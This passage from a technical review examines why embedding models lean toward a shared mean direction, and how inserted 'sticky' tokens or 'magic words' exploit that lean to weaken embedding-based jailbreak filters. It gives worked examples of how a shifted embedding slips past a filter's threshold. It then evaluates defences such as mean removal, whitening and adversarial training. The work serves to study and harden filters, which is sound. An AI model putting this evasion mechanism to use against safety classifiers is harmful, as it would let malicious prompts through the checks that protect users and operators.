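Contrastive training pushes the embeddings of non-matching texts apart, so it should spread them more evenly, and it generally does when the spread is measured by variance. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured an IsoScore of 0.019 for BERT-large, using the vector of its first token, and 0.161 for SimCSE, a contrastively trained version of the same model. In Parupudi's study, the four models that used the largest fraction of their dimensions had all been trained contrastively.

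Contrastive loss depends only on differences between cosines, so a long mean vector is a problem only because it leaves less room for those differences. The room needed depends on the temperature τ. With τ = 0.05, a matching text whose cosine is 0.1 higher than that of a non-matching text gets e² ≈ 7 times the weight in the loss. With τ = 0.01, it gets e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times the weight. At the lower temperature, the model can almost fully minimize the loss while all its cosines stay between 0.7 and 1. This could explain how the E5 models combine a very long mean vector with well-spread variance. The three Mistral models are consistent with this explanation. Contrastive training raised the fraction of dimensions in use from 0.4% to 0.8% in E5-Mistral and 2.8% in SFR, but the average similarity of random pairs fell only slightly, from 0.47 to about 0.41.

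Training can also lengthen the mean vector. The audit by Ren and colleagues includes GIST-all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which by its name is a further-trained version of all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The original has ‖μ‖ = 0.19 and the GIST version 0.82, which raises the average similarity of unrelated sentences from 0.04 to 0.67. If the two models share their vocabulary and attention layers, as their names suggest, neither rare words nor the design of self-attention can explain the difference. Those two factors may explain why language models' vectors favor one direction in the first place, but the length of a finished embedding model's mean vector seems to depend more on the last stage of training.

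## Why can a few tokens move the vector of a whole text?

A few stray tokens can change a text's embedding far more than their number or meaning would suggest. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) studies "sticky tokens", which make a text about equally similar to every other text when inserted several times. These tokens probably push the embedding along the mean direction μ̂. A filter's training data hardly vary in that direction, so a classifier learns little about what a change there means.

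### The definition and the audit

To define sticky tokens, Chen and colleagues first embed every entry in a model's vocabulary as a text of its own and take the average cosine similarity u over all pairs. With f as the embedding model, a token t is sticky if, for all sentences s₁ and s₂,

|cos(f(s₁), f(s₂ with n copies of t)) − u| ≤ ε

The condition must hold whether the n copies are inserted at the start of s₂, at the end, or at random positions. Taken literally, it is too strict, because an altered text always has a similarity of 1 with itself. The condition makes sense only for a chosen set of ordinary sentences.

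The audit covered 40 checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) from 14 model families. For each checkpoint, Chen and colleagues shortlisted about 2% of the usable vocabulary and tested the shortlist on sentence pairs from standard similarity benchmarks, with n = 8 and a separate ε for each model. They found 868 sticky tokens, between 2 and 103 per checkpoint and 22 on average. Even in the worst case, only about one vocabulary entry in 700 was sticky. The total includes repeats because related models often share sticky tokens, and one special token accounts for 12 of the 868.

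The counts are hard to compare between models because the tolerance ε is large for some of them. For a SimCSE model built on RoBERTa, u is 0.88 and ε is 0.15, so any similarity of 0.73 or more counts as close to u. To save computation, Chen and colleagues tested only sentence pairs whose similarity was below u, so the audit confirms only that sticky tokens raise low similarities. The evidence that they also lower high ones comes from plots of single tokens in six models.

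### Pulling similarities towards a typical value

Splitting each embedding into two parts shows how the same change can raise some similarities and lower others. Write

e = aμ̂ + r

where a is the cosine similarity between e and the mean direction, and r is perpendicular to μ̂. (The earlier remainder, e − μ, could still have a small part along μ̂, but this r has none.) Since e has length one, r has length √(1 − a²), so a larger a leaves less room for r. The similarity of two texts is

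cos(e, e′) = aa′ + r · r′

The product aa′ is nearly the same for any two ordinary texts, so only r · r′ can distinguish related texts from unrelated ones.

Suppose ordinary texts all have a = 0.80, which gives r a length of 0.60. If inserted tokens raise one text's a to 0.95, the length of its r falls to 0.31, about half the original. The calculation assumes that the tokens shorten r without changing its direction. The table compares this altered text with two ordinary ones. The unrelated text has an r perpendicular to the altered text's r, and the close match has an r whose cosine with the altered text's r is 0.9.

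| a of the altered text | Length of its r | Similarity with the unrelated text | Similarity with the close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (unaltered) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both similarities move towards 0.80, one from below and the other from above. If the two ordinary texts were stored attacks, a filter with a threshold of 0.75 would start to block the altered text as a match for an unrelated attack. A filter with a threshold of 0.95 would now miss the close match.

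The embedding model sentence-t5-base seems to behave this way. A text's average similarity with ordinary texts is a‖μ‖, and Ren and colleagues measured ‖μ‖ = 0.84 for this model. Two random sentences therefore have an average similarity of 0.84² ≈ 0.71, while a text pointing exactly along μ̂ would average 0.84. Chen and colleagues found that repeating a sticky token pulled similarities to about 0.8, which implies a ≈ 0.8/0.84 = 0.95. This rough estimate combines two studies, neither of which measured how far sticky tokens move a text along μ̂.

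### What the classifier has not learned

In real models a does vary a little. If a model with 768 dimensions and ‖μ‖ = 0.80 spread its remaining variation evenly across those dimensions, the standard deviation of a would be √(0.36/768) ≈ 0.02, and a text with a = 0.95 would be about seven standard deviations above the average. Real variation is less even. Ren and colleagues found a cosine of 0.51 between the mean direction and the direction of greatest variance in one Snowflake model, so a probably varies more in that model.

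With the split, the score of a logistic regression becomes

z = (w · μ̂)a + w · r + b

If a is 0.80 for every training prompt, the weight on a (w · μ̂) and the offset b affect the fit only through the total 0.80(w · μ̂) + b. A weight of 0 with an offset of −1, a weight of 10 with an offset of −9, and a weight of −10 with an offset of 7 all give the same training scores, so we can't tell from the training data which is right. For a prompt with a = 0.95, however, they add −1, 0.5 and −2.5 to the score.

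The usual penalty on large weights pushes the weight on a towards zero. But if malicious and harmless training prompts happen to differ slightly in a, perhaps because the prompts in one group are longer, the fitted weight may still be nonzero.

Even with a weight of zero, the shorter r can change the filter's decision. With an offset of −1, a malicious prompt with w · r = 1.8 scores 0.8, so a filter with the usual threshold at z = 0 blocks it. When a rises from 0.80 to 0.95, w · r shrinks to 0.94 and the score to −0.06, and the filter lets the prompt through. w · r is still positive, which correctly indicates a malicious prompt, but it is now too small to outweigh the offset. With a positive offset, the same change would make the filter block some harmless prompts instead.

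Each coordinate that a random forest tests contains part of aμ̂ as well as part of r, so a can affect the verdict even though the forest has no single weight on it. None of the forest's training examples show what the verdict should be when a is 0.95.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a related result for small neural networks. It assumes that all the training data lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Training then leaves the first layer's weights at their random starting values in directions perpendicular to that subspace, so the network still responds to changes in directions where the training data never varied. Under further conditions, a small change in such a direction flips the network's classification, and the same change works for many inputs. Smaller starting weights or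 a penalty on large weights makes the network more robust.

The proof requires many unused directions. For a single one, such as μ̂, it guarantees a minimum sensitivity with only 6% probability. The theorem is therefore more relevant to the many other directions that an uneven embedding model hardly uses.

*Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can exploit the bias towards μ̂ to weaken embedding filters on prompts. In some cases, the attack cut the filters' AUC from 0.86–0.88 to below 0.5. It also transferred to some extent between embedding models.

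### How much accuracy do sticky tokens cost?

Chen and colleagues also measured the damage on ordinary tasks. They added sticky tokens to the texts of 16 benchmark tasks, making each text 10% longer, and repeated the test with the same number of random tokens because any stray text can lower accuracy. The table shows some of the scores, where higher is better.

| Model and task | Unaltered | Random tokens | Sticky tokens |
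|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base, retrieval (NFCorpus) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| sentence-t5-base, retrieval (SciFact) | 45.8 | 44.6 | 26.8 |
| sentence-t5-base, clustering (Biorxiv) | 23.1 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| sentence-t5-base, classification (average of three tasks) | 65.9 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B, retrieval (SciFact) | 79.6 | 79.7 | 72.6 |
| UAE-Large, retrieval (SciFact) | 73.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 |
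| UAE-Large, clustering (newsgroups) | 51.7 | 40.5 | 47.2 |

In one of the worst cases, sticky tokens cut sentence-t5-base's retrieval score by more than half on NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents, while random tokens barely lowered it. But this model is not typical. In the main comparison, which covers five models on six retrieval and clustering tasks, sticky tokens lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points more than random tokens did. The difference shrinks to 0.8 points when sentence-t5-base is excluded. UAE-Large lost more from random tokens than from sticky ones when clustering newsgroup posts.

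The classification tasks are closest to what a filter does, and the losses there were mostly small. Over 11 models and three tasks (sorting banking questions, emotions and spoken commands), sticky tokens lowered the average score by 3.6 points and random tokens by 2.7. In 13 of the 33 comparisons, random tokens did at least as much damage as sticky tokens. A trained classifier can compensate for a shift that all texts share, as it can for a long mean vector.

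These results may still understate the risk to a filter. Chen and colleagues inserted the tokens into the datasets' texts but don't say whether these included the texts used to train the classifiers. If they did, the classifiers could adapt to the shift in a way that a filter trained on clean prompts could not.

### Attention to the inserted tokens

An inserted token affects a mean-pooled embedding in two ways. Its own vector enters the average, and it can change the other tokens' vectors through the transformer's attention mechanism. The first effect alone is usually small. Suppose one token in ten is new and all the token vectors have the same length. According to *Why Mean Pooling Works*, the token vectors within a text tend to lie close together, so the average of the other nine is almost as long as each of them. The new token's own vector can then turn the pooled vector by only about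 6°. Raising a from 0.84 to 0.95 takes a turn of at least 15°, which such a small insertion could cause only if the new token had an unusually long vector or changed the other tokens' vectors.

Chen and colleagues appended sticky or random tokens to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and measured the attention weights from the other tokens to the appended ones in sentence-t5-base. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so a weight above 0.4 means that more than 40% of that token's attention goes to a single token. Sticky tokens received weights this high more often than random tokens did. The difference was moderate in the first six layers, grew in the later ones and peaked near the end.

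A token's influence depends on both its attention weight and its value, a vector computed from the token that the model multiplies by the weight. A token with a weight of 0.4 and a value of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.04, while one with a weight of 0.05 and a value of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.05. Chen and colleagues measured only attention weights, which don't establish their conclusion that sticky tokens dominate the model's internal representation.

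Many language models give a lot of attention to an "attention sink", a token with little meaning, such as the one that marks the start of a text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports sinks across many kinds of transformer, including at structural markers in BERT-style models. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), early tokens that act as sinks can have small values, so the attention they receive hardly affects the result. Removing the inserted tokens' values and checking whether the embedding returns to its old position would therefore be a better test of their influence than measuring attention.

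### Where do sticky tokens come from?

The bias towards μ̂, the tokens and the loss of accuracy have all been measured, but why such tokens arise is still conjecture. Chen and colleagues suggest that a narrow cone of embeddings makes them possible, because a token can then pull texts towards a common focal point, "potentially the origin". But a cosine measure depends only on direction, and the origin has none, so μ̂ is a better candidate. The study also can't show that the cone is necessary, because the embeddings of all 40 checkpoints lean to one side. The two checkpoints that lean least by its measure, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, have 21 and 24 sticky tokens, which is about average.

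Another possible cause is that the model was barely trained on those tokens. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary separately, often from different text, so some entries rarely or never occur in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such under-trained tokens in many language models, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Many were unused reserved entries or fragments left over from building longer entries. In the layer that predicts the next token, the vectors of under-trained tokens come to share a direction, through the mechanism described earlier for rare words.

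Under-trained tokens can cause odd behaviour in language models, where researchers call them glitch tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) traces the first systematic account to 2023, when two researchers found tokens near the centre of the embedding space that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly. *GlitchPatch* (2026) identifies glitch tokens by asking a model to repeat them, spell them and count their characters. These tests would not reveal a sticky token in an embedding model, because it produces no text.

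Chen and colleagues write that sticky tokens often come from special or unused entries and from fragments of words in several languages. Special tokens make up 7% of the 868 sticky tokens, far more than their share of a typical vocabulary, and 22% contain characters outside the standard English alphabet. At least 70% are in neither group. Some of these may also be fragments, but many are ordinary English words, which are unlikely to lack training. A lack of training also can't explain why the markers that an embedding model adds to every text are sticky, because they occur constantly in training. But they normally appear only once or twice per text and always in the same places, so a model may never have learned to handle several of them in the middle of a sentence.

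The vocabulary can't be the whole explanation either. SFR-Embedding-Mistral has 46 sticky tokens and SFR-Embedding-2 has 2, although the two models have the same parameter count and vocabulary size. The audit even used a looser tolerance for SFR-Embedding-2. Later training probably matters, as it seems to for the length of the mean vector.

Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, offer a clue about what the mean direction represents. They passed embeddings from eight LLM-based models through the layer the original LLM uses to predict words. The highest-scoring words were usually related to the text. In the original LLMs, however, the largest component of the embeddings mainly favoured words with little meaning, such as "and" and "the". They apparently computed this component without first subtracting the mean, so it should nearly coincide with μ̂. Moving a text towards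 μ̂ might therefore make it look more like a text with no particular content, which would explain why its similarity to other texts becomes typical. But they did not study sticky tokens or find the same alignment with key words in most smaller, BERT-style embedding models, which make up much of the audit.

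## Does removing the shared direction make a filter sturdier?

If inserted tokens weaken a filter by pushing embeddings along the mean direction μ̂, an obvious remedy is to remove that direction from every embedding before classifying it. This takes almost no compute and leaves the embedding model unchanged, but it cancels only shifts along μ̂. The direct evidence that it protects a filter comes from one embedding model, tested on inputs that the researchers had chosen to defeat the uncorrected filter.

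### The corrections

Every correction starts with a large sample of ordinary texts, which gives an estimate of the mean vector μ. The simplest subtracts μ from each embedding e and rescales the result to length one:

e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖

Projection removes whatever component the embedding has along μ̂, and then rescales:

e′ = (e − (e · μ̂)μ̂) / ‖e − (e · μ̂)μ̂‖

Subtraction takes the same vector from every text, while projection takes more from a text that leans further towards μ̂.

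Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, remove more than the mean. They subtract μ, find the principal directions u₁, u₂, … of what remains, and remove the top D of them:

e′ = (e − μ) − Σᵢ (uᵢ · (e − μ)) uᵢ, for i from 1 to D

"All-but-the-Top" introduced this method for word vectors, whose top two directions largely reflected how common a word is. As a rule of thumb, it recommends removing about one direction per hundred dimensions.

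Standardising and whitening keep every direction but even out the variation. Standardising divides each coordinate j by its standard deviation σⱼ:

e′ⱼ = (eⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Whitening does the same along the principal directions, whose variances are λᵢ:

e′ᵢ = uᵢ · (e − μ) / √λᵢ

Whitened embeddings vary equally in every direction.

### What happens to a shifted embedding

Suppose μ = (0.8, 0, 0). A malicious prompt has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and inserted tokens move it to (0.95, 0.31, 0). Projection sets the first coordinate of both vectors to zero, and rescaling then turns both into (0, 1, 0). Any classifier that takes projected embeddings as input must classify the two prompts the same way.

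Subtraction also turns the original into (0, 1, 0), but it turns the altered vector into (0.15, 0.31, 0), which rescales to (0.44, 0.90, 0). The angle between the two prompts grows from 19° to 26°. Subtraction still helps, because the altered prompt's second coordinate is now 90% of the original's instead of 52%. This improvement comes from rescaling, since without it the second coordinates would stay at 0.6 and 0.31.

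Now suppose the tokens move the prompt to (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) instead, a shift perpendicular to μ̂. Both corrections turn this vector into (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its cosine similarity with the original prompt falls from 0.86 to 0.60. Distances between ordinary texts grow by the same factor, so the shift is no more harmful than before, but neither correction removes any of it.

Projection also becomes fragile for texts whose embeddings lie almost exactly along μ̂. If a unit-length embedding has a cosine of 0.99 with μ̂, the part left after projection has a length of only 0.14. Rescaling that part to unit length multiplies it by about seven, along with any small shift perpendicular to μ̂ that the inserted tokens cause.

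### Subtraction without rescaling

Subtracting μ alone makes almost no difference to a linear classifier that the operator refits afterwards, because a new offset compensates for the subtraction. With that offset, the old weights give every prompt the same score as before, including altered prompts. The same is true of a random forest, because refitting can shift each threshold by the same amount as its coordinate.

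Removing the shared direction greatly changes the effect of a fixed similarity threshold. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study that embeds transportation research papers, subtracting the mean, removing the top principal direction and standardising lowered the median cosine similarity between two papers from 0.833 to −0.010. An operator who applied the same steps but kept a rule like "block anything above 0.7" would block very little.

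Removing the shared direction also changes a vote that weights stored examples by similarity. Kang, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification*, classify table rows from a handful of labelled examples. The weight of each example's vote is proportional to exp(−angle), where the angle is between the example's embedding and the new row's, in radians. They found that subtracting the average embedding improved accuracy on all their datasets.

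The sticky-token example from the previous section helps explain why. An unaltered text there had a cosine of 0.96 with its close match and 0.64 with an unrelated text, so the match would get only 1.8 times the weight of the unrelated text. Projecting out μ̂ changes the cosines to 0.90 and 0, which raises that ratio to 3.1. Part of this gain is possible without the projection, because Kang and colleagues also tune a factor that makes the weights depend more sharply on the angle.

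### Results on general tasks

Ren and colleagues tested subtraction and projection, both with rescaling, on 38 embedding models and about 600 benchmark tasks per model. For each model they computed a t-statistic, the average change in score divided by its standard error, and counted the model as improved if it was above 2 and as worse if it was below −2. With projection, 29 models improved on the 323 classification tasks and none got worse. On the 182 retrieval tasks, 22 improved and 4 got worse, and most of the total benefit came from five Snowflake models.

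Models with longer mean vectors benefited more. The correlation between ‖μ‖ and the t-statistic for classification was 0.72 (95% CI 0.47 to 0.86). The average t was 3.9 for the 20 models with ‖μ‖ of at least 0.75 and about −0.3 for the two models below 0.3. Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with long mean vectors, so the 29 gains overstate how often the correction would help a randomly chosen model.

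With so many tasks, even a tiny average gain can produce a large t-statistic. The size of the effect is clearer in a comparison by Ren and colleagues, which covered more corrections on five models. The table shows the change in the average score across all task types, in percentage points.

| Model | ‖μ‖ | Subtract and rescale | Project and rescale | Subtract μ, remove top direction, rescale | Subtract only | Whiten and rescale |
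|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | +0.07 | −5.18 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.14 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.04 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.64 |

Every gain is below one percentage point, and whitening lowered the score of every model. Removing a random direction changed the scores by at most 0.03 points, so the gains depend on which direction is removed.

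Most of the benefit of subtraction disappears without rescaling. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the difference must come from tasks where length matters, such as those that train a classifier. Part of the gain may come from weakening the penalty on the classifier's weights. The benchmark's classification tasks train a logistic regression, which usually penalises large weights. With ‖μ‖ = 0.85, the remainder e − μ has a typical length of 0.53, and rescaling it to one nearly doubles every difference between texts. The classifier can then reach the same scores with weights about half as large, which makes the penalty about 3.6 times weaker. With ‖μ‖ = 0.19, the penalty hardly changes. If this explanation is right, the gain should grow with ‖μ‖, as it does, and an operator could get some of it by tuning the penalty. Ren and colleagues did not test this.

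### Projection or subtraction?

Ren and colleagues prefer projection because it is less sensitive to errors in the estimated mean. Write the estimate as μ + ε, and split the error ε into a part αμ̂ along the true mean direction and a part ε⊥ perpendicular to it. Before rescaling, subtraction leaves

e − μ − αμ̂ − ε⊥

Projection uses only the direction of the estimate, which an error along μ̂ doesn't change. If e − μ is nearly perpendicular to μ̂ and the error is small, projection leaves approximately

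e − μ − ε⊥

The derivation is sound, but the error it removes is tiny. If the component of ordinary texts along μ̂ has a standard deviation of 0.05, then α is typically 0.05/√100,000, or about 0.0002, for the 100,000 sentences in the study. An error that small can't explain why projection beat subtraction on retrieval for 35 of the 38 models.

A better explanation is that e − μ isn't always perpendicular to μ̂. The component along μ̂ varies between texts, and projection removes this variation while subtraction keeps it. In the table, projection clearly beats subtraction only for the Snowflake model, whose direction of greatest variance lies closest to μ̂ of all the models. Removing the top principal direction after subtraction also helped that model much more than the others. For a filter, removing variation along μ̂ is the stronger argument for projection, because inserted tokens shift embeddings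 along that direction.

Projection still depends on having the right direction. As described earlier, an instruction to classify the text turned the mean vector of multilingual-e5-large-instruct by 30° and lengthened it to 0.926. If an operator estimated μ̂ without the instruction and then projected it out of embeddings made with the instruction, the rescaled embeddings would still have a mean vector of length about 0.77, judging from that angle and length. The sample used to estimate μ̂ should therefore have the same instruction as the live prompts.

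### Why whitening does harm

Whitening's good reputation comes from results on older models. In *WhiteningBERT* (2021), whitening raised BERT's average score on seven sentence-similarity tasks from 63.0 to 67.8 and RoBERTa's from 59.5 to 67.2. Neither model had contrastive training, and the variance of their embeddings is concentrated in a few directions.

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, reproduced the improvement for BERT on sentence similarity but found that whitening made OpenAI's embeddings worse. They also tested classification with eight models on seven datasets, averaging over five variants of whitening, and accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 comparisons. Average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.6% for Sentence-BERT, from 84.5% to 77.3% for OpenAI's model and from 81.4% to 66.4% for LLaMA 2. They reached the same overall conclusion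 when they used logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests as classifiers.

Whitening can hurt a linear classifier by changing how it trains. Whitening is reversible as long as every variance is above zero, so any weights on the original embeddings can be converted to weights on the whitened ones that give identical scores. But training may not find the same weights. Suppose the embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one principal direction and 0.005 along another. Whitening multiplies differences along the first by 10 and along the second by 200. If the second direction holds mostly noise, the classifier can now accidentally fit that noise with much smaller weights, so a penalty on large weights no longer discourages it from doing so.

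Ahnouch and Elaachak measured this shift in importance in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), mainly in models that embed images. Before whitening, the leading directions accounted for 66% to 69% of the embeddings' squared length. Afterwards they accounted for only 9% to 27%, and the rest came from directions that had barely varied before.

The problem gets worse when the sample is too small. One of Forooghi and colleagues' datasets has only 3,777 product reviews, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of a LLaMA embedding. If they estimated the variances from those reviews alone, some were zero or nearly zero, and whitening divides by their square roots. Accuracy on that dataset fell from 90% to 61% for the first LLaMA model. But whitening also lowered all five scores for Ren and colleagues, who used 100,000 sentences, so sample size isn't the whole explanation.

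The property that hurts classification can help find unusual inputs. The squared length of a whitened vector, the Mahalanobis distance, is large when a text departs from the average in a direction where texts rarely vary. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) applies this distance to a language model's internal states. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that the distance ranks inputs well by how atypical they are, but that thresholds derived from a bell curve were wrong by orders of magnitude. Unusual prompts also aren't necessarily malicious.

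### Does the correction protect a filter?

Liang and colleagues tested subtraction with rescaling as a defence for filters built on sentence-t5-base. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on JailbreakBench. Inserted words had lowered the AUC of these filters to close to chance. Subtraction with rescaling reversed much or all of that loss and also raised the AUC on unaltered texts. Standardising gave little protection and sometimes lowered the AUC.

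They attribute the difference to noise. Ordinary embeddings vary very little along μ̂, so dividing by the standard deviation in that direction magnifies a shift along it. This explanation fits whitening, where a move from 0.80 to 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02 becomes a move of 7.5 units. It fits standardising less well, because standardising works on single coordinates and μ̂ is usually spread over many of them. The lack of a step that rescales each text's embedding to length one may matter more. Standardising is a linear operation that treats every text alike, so a refitted linear classifier can largely undo it. It also doesn't restore the part of the embedding that the inserted tokens have shortened, whereas rescaling restores most of it, as in the example above.

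The result shows only that the defence worked against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Liang and colleagues chose the inserted words for their effect on the original embeddings and did not choose new ones against the corrected filter. An attacker who knows about the correction could look for inputs that shift embeddings in other directions, which the correction doesn't remove. When Liang and colleagues say the correction can "eradicate the risk", they refer only to the words they had found. They also did not report detection at a false positive rate of 1%, and a higher AUC doesn't guarantee that it improved.

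In the later benchmark study, which shares two authors with this one, subtraction and projection both made the same model, sentence-t5-base, worse at retrieval, with t-statistics of −4.0 and −3.8. An application that uses the same vectors for search and filtering should probably correct only the copy that goes to the filter. The benchmark study measured accuracy on ordinary tasks and did not repeat the attack.

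A later paper, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026), tested whether reducing embeddings' lean toward a shared direction makes them more stable in general. It first compared seven retrieval models and found that those with a higher average cosine similarity lost more accuracy when queries contained misspellings or synonyms. On the search dataset MS MARCO, the correlations were 0.91 for misspellings and 0.97 for synonyms. These models were also easier to fool with documents written to appear in unrelated search results (a correlation of 0.91).

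Seven models is a small sample, and those with a low average cosine may be sturdier for some other reason. Li and colleagues therefore reduced the shared direction directly, by fine-tuning a small Qwen3 embedding model with an extra penalty on the average cosine between documents. This lowered the average from 0.80 to 0.14 on a set of financial texts. Retrieval accuracy on that set stayed the same, but the model did not become consistently more robust to any of five kinds of rewording, including misspellings and synonyms.

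This is good evidence that a high average cosine is a symptom of fragility rather than its cause, at least for ordinary rewording. The geometry is consistent with this, since there is no particular reason to expect misspellings and synonyms to move a text along μ̂. Li and colleagues did not report testing the retrained model against deliberately chosen inputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a correction protects against tokens that do move a text in that direction.

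### Is an uneven spread a defect?

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that unevenness is part of what makes embeddings useful for classification. A linear classifier works best when texts with the same label have nearly the same embedding. The researchers argue that an even spread requires all texts to be far apart, and conclude that embeddings can't both form clear clusters and be evenly spread.

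They checked this by adjusting embeddings directly, step by step, to help a linear classifier on four tasks. One task was to separate positive from negative film reviews, starting from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings. As training went on, texts with the same label clustered more tightly and IsoScore fell. The correlation between the tightness of the clusters and IsoScore ranged from −0.81 to −0.98.

The conclusion does not hold in general. IsoScore depends on how the variance is divided among directions, not on its total, but the proof treats a larger total distance between texts as a more even spread. The even set from earlier, (±1, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1), gives a counterexample. If each of the six points has a tight cluster of texts with its own label, the clusters are perfectly separate and IsoScore is still 1. With only a few labels, however, tight clusters do conflict with an even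 spread. A filter has two labels, and two tight clusters vary almost entirely along the line between them.

This argument counts against whitening and, to some extent, against removing top principal directions, but not against removing the mean. IsoScore doesn't depend on the mean, so subtracting μ doesn't change the score. A filter's embeddings can have a short mean vector and still keep malicious and harmless prompts in separate clusters. Mickus and colleagues also note that their argument is about the best arrangement of the training texts and doesn't settle whether enforcing an even spread would help on new ones.

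Tsukagoshi and Sasano's work on instructions supports the view that the right amount of unevenness depends on the task. Classification instructions make embeddings very uneven, but the embeddings still work well for classification, even when drastically shortened. Retrieval accuracy fell faster as the embeddings got shorter, since ranking documents requires finer distinctions. With a classification instruction, the directions with the most variance may therefore be the ones a filter needs. Mu and Viswanath's rule of thumb would remove about 36 of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 dimensions, but with such instructions its embeddings use only about 20, so the rule would probably delete most of what distinguishes one text from another.

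Even removing only the mean can improve an overall result while making results within subgroups worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares survey data with the distances between a language model's internal vectors for demographic groups. Subtracting the mean raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30. But the correlation fell within each of the three types of group tested, where the comparison mattered most. In one case it fell from 0.46 to 0.38. A correction could similarly make a filter better at telling attacks from general traffic but worse at telling a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject. An operator can check for this by measuring the AUC separately on matched pairs of such requests, before and after the correction.

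## Which other defences help, and at what cost?

Removing the mean direction from a finished embedding cancels shifts along that one direction. Other defences act earlier, on the text or the embedding model, or later, on the classifier and the stages after it. Most of the evidence for these other defences comes from related tasks such as search and sentiment classification, so they may help an embedding filter more or less than they helped in those tasks.

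### Cleaning the text

Odd characters are easiest to deal with before the embedding model reads them. Text normalisation converts different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form. It can strip invisible characters, replace unusual variants of a letter with the plain one, and correct spelling. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) cite earlier work to say that spelling checkers can often undo attacks on single characters, but their own tests cover only changes of whole words. A spelling checker can't undo a swap to a correctly spelled synonym.

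Synonym encoding tries to deal with those too, by giving all the words in a group of synonyms the same code before the text reaches the classifier. Bouri and Saoud compare it with other defences on a small network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. An automated search for damaging synonyms cut the undefended network's accuracy from 89.7% to 0.6%. With synonym encoding, accuracy was 87.6% on unaltered reviews and 62.2% under this attack. A prompt filter might lose more accuracy on unaltered text than a review classifier does, because if "kill" and "murder" share a code, a question about how to kill a frozen program looks more like a threat.

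Normalisation can damage program code, names and foreign words, because they look like spelling mistakes. If the filter classifies the cleaned text but the LLM receives the original, the verdict applies to a text that the LLM never sees. Sending the cleaned text to both solves this, but it may damage code that a user wants help with.

Vocabulary cleaning would remove or reject the tokens that shift embeddings most. Sticky tokens are few, and the special tokens among them are easy to reject because ordinary users have little reason to type them. But many sticky tokens are ordinary English words, which a filter can't delete without damaging harmless prompts. Operators would also need to redo the list for every new embedding model. Vocabulary cleaning could plausibly help, but an operator would need to measure detection before and after it to confirm a benefit.

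### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows the model altered texts during training, so that it learns to score them correctly. In its general form, it looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training text with label y, and A(x) is the set of altered versions that the developer wants to guard against. The inner maximisation finds the altered version with the highest loss under the current model. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss.

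Finding the true maximum is infeasible for text. If each of 20 words has eight possible replacements, there are 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹. Developers therefore use an approximate search, often with a single step. The choice of A(x) matters even more, because the formula doesn't reward the model for handling changes outside that set.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how far such training carries over from one kind of change to another. They trained three kinds of model that score texts. Their retriever is the closest to an embedding filter, because it averages token vectors into one embedding and compares embeddings by cosine similarity. For most kinds of training, they altered each text in one step and added a penalty whenever the altered version x′ scored higher than the original:

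penalty = w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

where s is the score and w sets the strength of the penalty. Another kind of training shifts the token vectors themselves by a small amount in a damaging direction instead of editing the text.

The table gives results for the retriever. The first two columns of figures give the average number of editing steps needed to push an irrelevant passage to the top of the search results, counting failures as 512 steps. The third column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score. The last column shows ordinary search accuracy, from 0 to 100.

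| Training | Steps with simple edits | Steps with optimised token swaps | Inserted sentence raises score | Search accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 16 | 31.2% | 57.0 |
| Simple edits | 161 | 20 | 29.5% | 57.4 |
| Token swaps | 66 | 18 | 30.2% | 56.8 |
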